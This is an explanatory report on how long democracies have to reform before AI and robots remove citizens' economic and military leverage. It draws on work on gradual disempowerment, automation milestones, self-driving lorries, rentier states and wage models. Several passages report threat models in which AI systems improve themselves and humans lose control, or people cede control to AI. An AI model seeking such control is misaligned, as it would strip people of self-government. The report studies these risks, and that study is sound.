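# How long democracies have to act before AI and robots make human work unnecessary

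## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some desk work, and companies are building driverless vehicles and general-purpose robots to do physical work. Some researchers and economists expect machines to eventually do nearly all of both. Most writing about that prospect concerns jobs and incomes, but a smaller literature concerns political power. Its central claim is that citizens have leverage over their governments as long as states and economies need what citizens do, and that democracies have to reform their institutions before AI and robots may end that need.

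David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, stated the premise in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud co-wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their participation step by step. If the premise holds, the practical question is whether the leverage people have from being needed will last as long as reform takes.

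### The window and economic redundancy

The window is the time left in which citizens can still secure political reform because the state and the economy need their participation. It can close while people still have jobs and vote, if their refusal to work would no longer trouble anyone in power. Any single closing date is a simplification, because the window can narrow for years before it closes. For example, the share of a country's output that a general strike would stop might fall gradually from a half to a twentieth.

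On this argument, the window closes with economic redundancy, when the economy would lose little or nothing if people stopped working. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the most exact measure of this in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It is the share of its output that a sector would lose if all the people left it. If Y is the sector's output with people and Y₀ is what the machines would produce alone, the share lost is (Y − Y₀)/Y. In farming today the loss is 100%, because combine harvesters need people to operate them.

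Cotra marks three points on this scale. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the loss first drops below 100%, meaning machines can barely keep it running without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now makes the computer play worse.

Workers could still have a lot of leverage at parity, because people and machines make each other more productive and the two losses can add up to more than 100%. A sector at parity might lose 70% of its output without its machines and 60% without its people. Economic redundancy lies close to supremacy, where a sector would lose almost no output without its people. The exact threshold is partly a matter of choice. For the automation of AI research, Cotra used a loss of less than 25%, which she called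 "pretty arbitrary". She warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast.

### Four events, and the case of lorry driving

Public discussion often runs together four events that can happen years apart:

- Capability: machines can do a job as well as the people who do it now.
- Cost advantage: machines can do it more cheaply, once the buyer has counted equipment, supervision and repairs.
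- Replacement: employers have handed the job over to machines.
- State independence: the government no longer relies on people for its revenue, its administration or its defence.

Long-distance lorry driving is a useful test because companies have worked on automating it for a decade and much of the cost is public. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes a boom in self-driving vehicles in the mid-2010s, a "graveyard" of failed lorry start-ups in the early 2020s, and only now "signs of life". The American company Aurora Innovation launched its commercial driverless service on 1 May 2025, with early runs between Dallas and Houston (Husch Blackwell, *Autonomous trucking developments*). A couple of weeks later, the manufacturer Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs, and in July 2026 it still had no plans to take drivers out, according to *Aurora advances third-generation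 hardware work* (Transport Topics, 2026). Another company, Kodiak, had not begun driverless long-haul service by September 2026, but it had completed 93% of its safety case and was aiming for the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Kodiak*, 2026).

Even Aurora's lorries can't yet do all of a lorry driver's job, though they can drive themselves on some motorway routes. In a pilot with the distributor McLane, according to Trucking Dive, the software drove the long middle stretch and McLane's own drivers made the local deliveries.

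A cost advantage is harder to establish. The American Transportation Research Institute (2026) put the average cost of running a lorry in the United States at $2.336 a mile in 2025. The driver's wages and benefits made up $1.028 of that, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). Aurora plans to charge about 85 cents a mile. A haulier paying that instead of a driver would save roughly 18 cents a mile, a little under 8% of the total cost.

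The equipment could use up most of that saving if a haulier has to pay for it on top of Aurora's fee. Sensors, computers and software add $125,000 to $150,000 to the price of a $200,000 tractor unit, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026), though Goldman Sachs expects the figure to fall to between $35,000 and $40,000 by 2035. Spread over a million miles, today's premium comes to 12.5 to 15 cents a mile. Longer driving hours would help offset it. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes more than 15 hours of continuous driving, while federal rules limit a human driver to 11. Aurora's fee also doesn't show what the service costs to provide. The company lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Most of its spending went on research, which may pay off later, but so far the 85 cents is evidence only of what Aurora hopes to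 charge.

Replacement has barely started. Aurora had 25 lorries operating in July 2026 and expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year, in a country where lorries move more than 30 million tons of goods a day. Paxton reports that one haulier, Hirschbach, has agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped vehicles, and that production should reach 1,000 in 2027. Politics also affects the pace. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reported that California issued its first permits to test driverless lorries in August 2026, days after the Teamsters, the drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed.

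Other technologies face similar delays. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how some systems have to fail in real conditions before their makers can improve them, and how the public may not want to be the test subjects. The journalist Timothy B. Lee adds the need for factories and regulatory approval. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he argues that Waymo has working driverless taxis but will still need years before most taxis are driverless. There has been a gap between ability and impact in office work too, although it needs no road testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, now several versions old, matched industry experts on GDPval, a costly benchmark built from real job tasks, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the economic effects at the time as muted.

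Automating one occupation cannot make a state independent of its people's work. If every lorry drove itself, drivers would lose the power to stop freight by striking. Workers have used that kind of power to their benefit. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, recounts how striking American dockworkers won protections against fully automated equipment. But even without the drivers, the government would still rely on all other workers. By Dorrell's figures, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain. A state that lost this revenue would need another source before it could ignore the people who used to pay those taxes.

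The four events don't have to happen in order. For example, a government that drew most of its revenue from a few AI companies could lose interest in wage-earners while most of them still had work.

### Reform time

Reform time is the time from recognising a problem to having a working institution that answers it. It has four parts:

reform time = recognition + agreement + enactment + implementation

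Recognition is the time it takes for enough people to accept that there is a problem. Agreement is the search for a remedy that a majority will support, enactment is the passage of the law, and implementation covers the budget, staff, rules and court cases that follow. Reform succeeds only if these four stages together take less time than the window. The resulting institution must also last after citizens lose their leverage, because a government that no longer needed them could leave the law unenforced or repeal it.

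Suppose, for illustration, that the window is 15 years and the four stages take three, four, two and three years. Reform finishes with three years to spare. If recognition takes seven years instead of three, reform finishes a year late, even though parliament worked at the same speed. Recognition may well be the slowest stage, because people notice lost jobs far more readily than benchmark scores. If voters wait for replacement before they act, they have only the interval between replacement and state independence, which nobody has measured.

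### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters have asked about machines, not about when citizens will lose their leverage. Statisticians have counted workers and recorded wages. Six measures recur in the evidence.

| Measure | Meaning | Event it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Capability and cost advantage |
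| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Capability and cost advantage |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability, in one occupation |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | An AI matches or beats the best human specialists at almost every kind of mental work | Capability, without physical work |
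| Labour force participation rate | The fraction of adults working or looking for work | Replacement |
| Labour share | The fraction of national income paid to workers | Replacement, indirectly |

The definitions of HLMI and full automation of labour come from a series of surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016, with results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), both definitions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so neither requires that machines actually replace workers. The definitions sound almost identical, yet respondents' even-chance date for full automation of labour was about 70 years later than their date for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that respondents may have ignored the instruction and answered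 the question about occupations as if it concerned adoption. If so, even specialists confuse capability with replacement.

HLMI doesn't always mean the same thing. One group of respondents in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) answered a question about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That definition leaves out the last tenth of tasks and has no condition about cost. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is looser still. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition, but Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

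Automated Coder and TED-AI are terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has defined Automated Coder in two ways. In its *AI Futures Model* (2025), an Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its engineers than give up the AI. The later definition, used in the table, amounts to Cotra's parity applied to coding. A company could meet it and still suffer badly if its engineers left.

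The two labour statistics usefully record what has already happened, but they are poor measures of power. Participation falls when a population ages or the young study for longer, and it could stay high even if most jobs were no longer needed. The labour share can fall while workers remain indispensable. If a workforce's share of national income fell from 60% to 40% but production would still stop without it, its threat to strike would be just as serious. None of the six directly measures the loss of political leverage, so any estimate of the window has to be inferred from them.

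### Reading a forecast

A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. A probability distribution gives the chance for every date, which shows how unsure the forecaster is. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Lifland's dates have since moved earlier, but the lopsided shape is common. The early dates matter most for reform, because a programme timed to finish at the median would have a 50% chance of being too late.

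A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumptions hold. The AI Futures Project said in its mid-2026 update that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. These dates help estimate how short the window could be, but they leave out anything a democracy might do to lengthen it.

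## Why being needed may protect citizens, and when that protection would end

Monarchs and dictators have run nearly all states for most of the five thousand years that states have existed. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of centuries and then lost it. Democracy became common only in the past two hundred years, around the time economies industrialised. Two hundred years is too short to show that democracy will last. European witch-hunting lasted about as long before it died out, although Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer.

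If industry helped democracy to spread by making ordinary people more useful to those in power, automation could reverse the effect. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments treat citizens well partly because they need them.
2. AI and robots will eventually remove that need.
3. Without it, votes and legal rights will not be enough to protect people.
4. Citizens can use the leverage they have now to build institutions that would survive its loss.

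The third premise is the most disputed. Most of the evidence on it comes from the history of voting rights and from countries that depend on oil revenue.

### How the argument works

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of why being needed matters. It argues that people keep economies, states and cultures working in their favour partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because these systems would stop without human labour and thought. For example, a government funds schools because voters ask for them, but also because a country without educated workers would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence on people may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

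This protection can fail without anyone plotting against the public. Companies adopt AI because their competitors do, and governments adopt it to keep up with other countries. The companies can then spend their profits lobbying for rules that favour more automation. Remedies can also do harm. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on it for their living at the same time as it stops needing their taxes.

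Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, put more weight on the motives of people in power. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes this income and weakens the threat. Drago and Laine also answer the common argument that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human. Parents may want human teachers, they say, but a state that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to pay for schools.

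In the 80,000 Hours interview *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy* (2026), Duvenaud also raises unrest and rivalry between states. People with no work and a state income would have the time and motive to campaign for a bigger share. Duvenaud thinks a state could not tolerate today's freedom to protest if 30% or 40% of people were in that position. More than a third of American adults already neither work nor look for work, most of them because they are retired, studying or caring for someone, so idleness alone can't be the problem. The danger would have to come from able adults who share a grievance and have no job to lose.

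Much depends on how strongly other countries compete. A government with no serious rival could let its people keep their power even if they produced nothing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, doubted that rivalry would be fierce enough to leave a prime minister no choice. The theory is also unsettled. Duvenaud described research in which competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare, and a reply in which two rival powers still spend heavily on it.

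Being needed has never guaranteed anyone a vote. Duvenaud points out that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers, but they have no say in how it governs. Plantation owners in the American South depended on the people they enslaved and still denied them political rights. Being needed limits how badly a ruler can treat people as a whole without losing what they provide. To get more than that, people must be able to act together to withhold what the ruler needs.

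### Four things a government needs from people

Citizens can refuse to pay taxes, work, fight or help run the government. AI could make each of these contributions less important at a different time, and some well before machines can do every job.

A government stops depending on taxes on work once it can raise the money elsewhere. The United States and Britain are some way from that point and still rely heavily on employment taxes. Drago and Laine note that in 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for rich countries' revenue sources to start resembling those of resource states.

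A government could come to rely less on taxing work even if nobody lost a job. Suppose it raises £100 billion a year, with £60 billion from work, £10 billion from AI companies and £30 billion from everything else. If the amount from AI companies rises to £110 billion and nothing else changes, the share from work falls from 60% to 30%. The government would then depend heavily on a few companies that might threaten to move abroad, which could give it a reason to favour them over voters. If people lived on state payments, sales taxes would not make the government rely on its citizens for money again, because those taxes would mostly return the state's own money.

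The power to stop production should last longest. It ends only with economic redundancy. That could come years after full automation of labour becomes feasible, because machines would first have to replace people in every sector that other sectors rely on, including machine repair.

Strikes could become much weaker while the economy still needs human labour. If AI displaced half of all office workers, many of them would compete for the remaining jobs, and employers could easily replace strikers. Workers could also lose the equipment that makes a protest effective. During the pandemic, Canadian lorry drivers who objected to a vaccine rule drove to the capital and blocked its streets for weeks. Duvenaud argues that nobody could do this if the lorries drove themselves. He also thinks Canada ended its lockdowns sooner than health officials wanted because the economy needed people back at work.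 That is harder to establish, since many voters also wanted the lockdowns to end.

A government's need for human soldiers and police protects citizens because those forces can refuse orders. According to Kulveit and colleagues, if a government does too much harm to the population from which it recruits, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse to carry out an order. Duvenaud gives the example of someone who announces on the radio that he is the new president. Today, people in government can phone soldiers they know and find out that it isn't true. With a robot army, control would depend only on who held the administrator's password.

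This protection could end long before full automation, because a government could control its citizens with machines that watch, arrest and fight, even if it still needed people to nurse and fix boilers. Surveillance alone might weaken the protection, if the authorities could spot a protest and break it up before it grew. People would keep some leverage as long as they built, fuelled and repaired the robots, but they might find it harder to use than soldiers do now. An order to fire on a crowd currently needs the cooperation of many soldiers on the spot, while a technician who services drones in another city might not even know about the order.

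Officials also protect citizens, because they interpret rules and can delay, leak or refuse a bad instruction. Leaders have good reasons to replace them with software, which is cheaper and can run all night. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems, if their owners can control them, do not build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Most administration is desk work, so AI could take it over before robots can do most physical jobs. A law requiring human approval would help only if the human understood the decision, and an official who signs thousands of AI-written rulings a day could hardly be exercising judgement.

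Duvenaud would not be very scared of a government run by machines if people were still indispensable in some important roles. That may be too hopeful, because the four kinds of leverage support one another. A government with automated police could break a strike that human police would have refused to attack. The strikers would still keep some power, because it is hard to get good work out of skilled people by force. But if machines replaced soldiers and officials first, democracies could run out of time to act well before the economy stopped needing people.

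### Why rulers gave people the vote

The best-known theory behind the argument comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why a rich elite would share power with people who will tax it. In their account, the poor can threaten a revolution only at certain moments, such as during a slump or after a lost war. The elite can offer them money at such a moment, but everyone knows it could stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they can then set taxes themselves in later years.

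In a simplified example with invented numbers, a revolution would be worth 5 a year to the poor, and the elite can hand over 8 in any year when it feels threatened. If threats arise in one year out of four, handouts average 2 a year, so the poor would do better to revolt and the elite has to offer them the vote. If threats arise in three years out of four, handouts average 6 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolution. The elite therefore gives the vote to people who pose a serious but rare threat. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

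Industrialisation also changed what the elite stood to lose. Landowners had a lot to fear from democracy, because a government can divide an estate among farmers much more easily than a factory. Factory owners also gained from some of what voters wanted, such as public schools, because they needed educated workers. Crowds could also gather more easily in cities, and unrest did more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

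Full automation would undo most of this. Owners would gain nothing from schools, and strikes would not hurt them. Most people would live on state payments, so voters would probably demand more redistribution. Owners would then have more to lose from democracy than they do now. However, the theory leaves out culture and ideas, and it cannot by itself explain the history of many countries.

It also gives reasons both for and against the third premise. If the vote is a way to make concessions last after the danger has passed, then it is meant to work when people have little leverage. Most democracies have gone for decades without a serious threat of revolution, and their citizens still vote. But a revolt or a general strike remained possible in those decades, and no democracy has yet faced the permanent loss of that threat. In Acemoglu and Robinson's later work, an elite that regains enough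 power can end democracy through a coup.

States have also needed citizens as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on citizens for taxes and military service. Drago and Laine find the same pattern in the ancient world. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield, but iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. Duvenaud's example is Prussia, which began educating its people in the 1700s because armies with muskets needed better-trained men.

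Prussia is limited evidence that being needed helps people get the vote. Military competition led Prussia to provide schools, but Prussians did not get an equal vote until the end of the First World War. The link is more direct in the several countries that gave more people the vote during or just after that war, when governments had asked soldiers and factory workers for enormous sacrifices. But reformers had been campaigning for decades, so the war may have affected only the timing.

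The decline of mass armies is a better test. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that precise long-range weapons made them less useful in the late twentieth. The United States and Britain ended conscription decades ago, and neither took the vote away from the men it no longer needed to draft. So democracy can survive when a government stops needing its citizens as soldiers, at least while it still needs their work and taxes.

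### What oil states show

Some governments already have a large income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse government and more poverty than others, a pattern known as the "resource curse". A ruler who can sell oil abroad has less need to educate people or to bargain with them over taxes.

Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. The example is imperfect because untapped minerals bring in no money, and decades of war would have impoverished the country anyway.

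The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog offer a more useful comparison, which Drago and Laine quote at length. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout the period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most of the population stayed in abject poverty.

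Some accounts of the curse miss this difference. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, groups Oman and Saudi Arabia with Venezuela as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Oman's record on child deaths is hard to reconcile with that claim. The paper mainly recommends that governments pass such a tax early, before they lose their reasons to serve the public, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the error.

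Eibl and Hertog explain the gap by the threat of revolt, which pushed Oman's ruler to share the money. This is only partly reassuring for citizens without work. On this account, a government can treat people well without needing their labour, but Oman's did so out of fear. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove that fear through surveillance and autonomous weapons, and they note that a ruler who has bought people off can always return to repression. Omanis also gained hospitals but not the power to choose their government.

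In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil wealth makes countries less democratic. They objected that oil states differ from other states in many ways besides oil, so a simple comparison can't isolate its effect. A Gulf monarchy, for example, might have stayed a monarchy without oil. They instead followed individual countries over long periods to see how each changed as it relied more on its resources. They found no general shift towards dictatorship, and in many of their tests greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

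Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined that evidence in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and found that oil did hold back democracy, but only from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. After governments took control of their oil industries, the money went to the rulers. On this reading, a resource endangers democracy when the government collects the income. AI's effect on democracy might then depend on whether its profits go to the state, stay with companies or reach the public directly. If companies keep the profits, they could use them to influence the state.

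Norway is the most encouraging case. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905 when it found oil, with capable officials, little corruption, working courts and an attentive press. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway's experience fits research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), also reported by Drago and Laine, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but that those already fairly democratic avoided the harm.

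Norway's experience supports the fourth premise, that institutions built in time can survive a windfall. But it is a test of only one of the four kinds of dependence, and only a partial one, because about 70% of the state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians still staff the army, the police and the ministries, and a general strike would bring the country to a halt. If oil had also replaced Norway's soldiers, officials and workers, the result might have been different.

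### The vote, pensioners and habit

The simplest objection is that people will still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this point when considering how AI might disempower people: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." If that is right, citizens can tax AI companies and ban robot police even if nobody needs their labour.

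Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, until neither they nor the voters understood what the government was doing. Duvenaud expects candidates to promise to protect human jobs and then find no workable way to do so, because slowing automation would put the country behind its rivals. This reply is strongest for policies that would put a country at a large disadvantage against others. It is much weaker against a rule that stops a president from having sole command of the police, because such a rule would do very little harm to the economy.

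Pensioners show that a group can have power without being productive. They don't work, yet governments in rich democracies protect their incomes and court their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and want the state to keep its promises. They also rely on the same police, courts and officials as everyone else. A government that tried to take the vote from pensioners would have to overcome opposition from millions of people whose work it needs. If nobody worked, pensioners would no longer have such allies. Their experience is therefore better evidence about a society in which half the adults don't work than about one in which none do.

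A third objection is that democratic habits would outlast the conditions that produced them. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that Britain would not cancel elections just because AI had taken everyone's job. Duvenaud agreed that nothing would happen immediately, but he expected that support for democracy and the public's ability to resist would weaken over time. He compared this to the British monarchy, which gradually lost its power to Parliament and other bodies but kept its ceremonies. Elections could likewise continue after voters had lost real power.

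Democracy could still last a long time out of habit. Countries do not quickly copy whichever system works best. Presidential and parliamentary governments have existed side by side for generations, and so have North and South Korea. The monarchy's decline also took centuries, and the royal family is still rich. If democracy faded that slowly, citizens might have decades to repair it, but they would have no way to force an unwilling government to accept the repairs.

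Duvenaud's main reason for hope is that AI could help people see the danger and coordinate against it. But a government might keep the most capable systems for itself and allow the public only versions that refuse to help organise serious opposition. He also notes that the founders of the leading AI companies, who understood the risks better than most, set up rival laboratories instead of cooperating.

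### Whether any time remains after full automation

None of the main statements of the argument includes an estimate of how long the window will last. In the interview, Duvenaud uses "window" for the present period, in which people have a lot of influence but are poor at coordinating. He expects their influence to fall and their ability to coordinate to rise, and for him the question is which will happen first. He gives no number of years. The only date in his forecasts is 2100, and he puts the chance of "doom" by then at 70% to 80%.

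That figure is a poor guide to when citizens will lose their leverage. It refers to a world in which almost everything Duvenaud values has been destroyed, which could come long after people had lost political power. The figure also depends on his values, and he would lower it to 5% or 10% if he thought a future full of competing machines was good.

Kulveit and colleagues quote one forecast with dates, by the researcher Andrew Critch. In 2024 Critch put an extra 50% chance on humanity gradually giving up control to AI and dying out as a result, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. This is a personal judgement about extinction, a much worse outcome than the loss of political leverage.

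Even if we knew exactly when all labour would be automated, we would not know how much time people would have afterwards, and there may be none. Plumbing, nursing and care work have proved hard to automate, whereas AI development is done on computers by people who are keen to automate it. If AI systems learned to improve themselves before robots could do manual jobs such as plumbing, they could be far more capable than people in most other respects by the time the last job was automated. Humans might already have lost control by then, in which case it would no longer matter whether elites still had a reason to tolerate democracy.

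Companies might instead build very capable AI as many separate systems, each doing a limited job such as designing drugs or managing a power grid, and none pursuing aims of its own. People could then keep governing themselves after full automation, and the political argument would apply in full. Their only income would come from the state or from investments, they could not strike, and their rights would rest on law and habit. Duvenaud thinks such a period could be long and comfortable, with good housing and cheap services, until land or energy became scarce.

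However, he does not think this is the most likely outcome. He expects people to lose some of their influence gradually, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then to lose the rest quickly through a coup or a failure to control AI. On that path, the chance to reform would end while many people still had jobs, so a government that waited for full automation would act too late.

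## What economic models say about when human work loses its value

If the chance to reform could end before full automation, governments need an earlier sign that people are losing their leverage. Economic models suggest that falling wages could be an unreliable sign, because wages could collapse while the economy still can't run without people, or stay high long after it can run without them.

### A race between automation and investment

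*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into tiny tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need. Adding up a column of figures needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, although people find it easy. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a frontier that moves up the ranking as computers improve.

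The tasks also depend on one another, so doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A restaurant with ten times as many cooking robots gains little if people still have to carry every plate. This makes the people who do the remaining tasks valuable, as long as there are plenty of machines for them to work alongside. In the model, labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than an equivalent machine, only while

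K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

In this model, one unit of machinery does as much as one worker on any task that machines can do. If machines can do half of all tasks, labour is scarce as long as there is more than one unit of machinery per worker. If they can do 90%, the economy needs more than nine units per worker, and at 99% it needs more than 99. To keep labour scarce, investment therefore has to speed up as the share of tasks machines can do approaches 100%.

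Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive and lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of machinery per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91% of tasks. From that point on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of machinery.

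Wages can rise indefinitely only if there are always some tasks that only people can do, and if automation is slow enough for investment to keep up. With the paper's parameters, the stock of machinery eventually grows by 18% a year, and wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks faster than that. If the share shrinks by only 1% a year, wages grow by about 2% a year.

No large economy has ever sustained growth of 18%. The figure follows from assuming that machines able to do everything would produce half their own value each year. If the stock of machines could grow by only 5% a year, wages would collapse whenever the share of human tasks shrank by more than 5% a year.

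If there is instead a limit to how complex a task people can do, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people invest. The collapse usually comes before full automation, because the amount of machinery needed to keep labour scarce grows without limit as automation nears the last tasks.

### How long wages last in the scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases. In each, machines can already do 61% of tasks at the start and workers receive 66% of income.

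| Scenario | What they assumed | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | They grow indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines soon take over many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | They collapse early and recover from about year 9 |

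The 20 years and 5 years are assumptions based on a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023. The order of events comes from the model itself. In the aggressive case, wages collapse about two years before machines can do everything. With these parameters, the wage falls to a little over a third of its starting level rather than to zero.

In the last scenario, wages would collapse much as they do in the aggressive case, but the fall would be temporary. For several years, a government could not tell from wages alone which of the two scenarios it was facing.

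Other assumptions move the dates a lot. When Korinek and Suh assumed that a tenth of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peaked after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual case. Labour stopped being scarce after 25 years, although there were always tasks that only people could do. Automating research has the opposite effect, because faster invention raises everyone's output. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two effects in one model, so it is unclear which is stronger.

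In the model's baseline case, limiting automation from about year 14 keeps wages growing, but output eventually becomes a small fraction of what it would have been without the limits.

A newer model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), covers only the years to 2030. It has modest, substantial and extreme scenarios but gives no probabilities for them. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share in the United States falls from 60% to 45%. Office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and nearly one in five is unemployed. Wages in all other jobs are about a third higher than without AI, because workers such as builders and electricians have become comparatively scarce.

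Even this case falls far short of making human work unnecessary. It would shift bargaining power from desk workers to people who do physical work. But the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. Anthropic, whose institute published the paper, sells AI. Korinek now heads the company's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026).

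### What caps a wage

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where the economy ends up rather than how it gets there. Restrepo, an economist at Yale University who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that people find a way to do every kind of work with computing power and that the supply of that power keeps growing without limit. For physical jobs, "computing power" includes the energy and equipment a machine needs.

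An employer can then choose between a person and a machine for every job. Suppose a machine needs 5 units of computing power to do what a person does in an hour, and each unit costs £2 to rent. The machine does that work for £10, so no employer will pay a person more than £10 an hour for it. Someone who used to earn £25 an hour has to accept the lower wage or find work that takes machines more computing power.

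Now suppose computing power is scarce, and drug companies that want it for research bid the rent up to £12 a unit. Automating the same hour of work would then cost £60, so replacing a worker paid £25 would not save money for now. If staff were hard to find, the wage could rise as far as £60. That limit would fall once companies had built enough computers to bring the rent down.

In Restrepo's model, computing power always earns some rent, because more of it is always useful. Human work therefore keeps some value, equal to the value of the computing power it saves. But this value stops growing while the rest of the economy keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

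How fast wages change depends on what limits automation. If companies know how to automate a job but lack the computers, wages adjust gradually as they build more. If they have spare computers but need better software, a breakthrough can cut the affected workers' wages almost immediately. Workers whose jobs haven't yet been automated may earn a large premium, then lose it when software can do the last of the tasks they are able to do.

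Restrepo also finds that total wages would be higher after AGI than before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He imagines a group of workers who move to an area without AI and produce as much as they did before AGI. In a competitive market, they must earn at least that much by staying, because otherwise the move would increase total output.

However, Restrepo's "before" is an economy with no computing power at all. Korinek and Suh start from something like today's economy, in which machines already raise wages a great deal. In their model too, the wage after the collapse is exactly what workers would earn if machines could do nothing. The two papers are therefore compatible, and workers could end up better off than they would be without machines but much worse off than they are now. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar objection in *Discussion*, a published reply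 to Restrepo, arguing that a move from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. Workers in the AI-free area would also have to outbid the AI economy for the land and minerals they need. Restrepo accepts that, because of this, his argument fails as first stated, though he expects AI to increase the supply of such resources.

### Wages and bargaining power

The threat of a general strike depends on how much the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. Wages don't measure this, because each wage measures only what an employer loses if one worker leaves. Today, a country where workers receive 60% of income would lose almost all its output in a total walkout.

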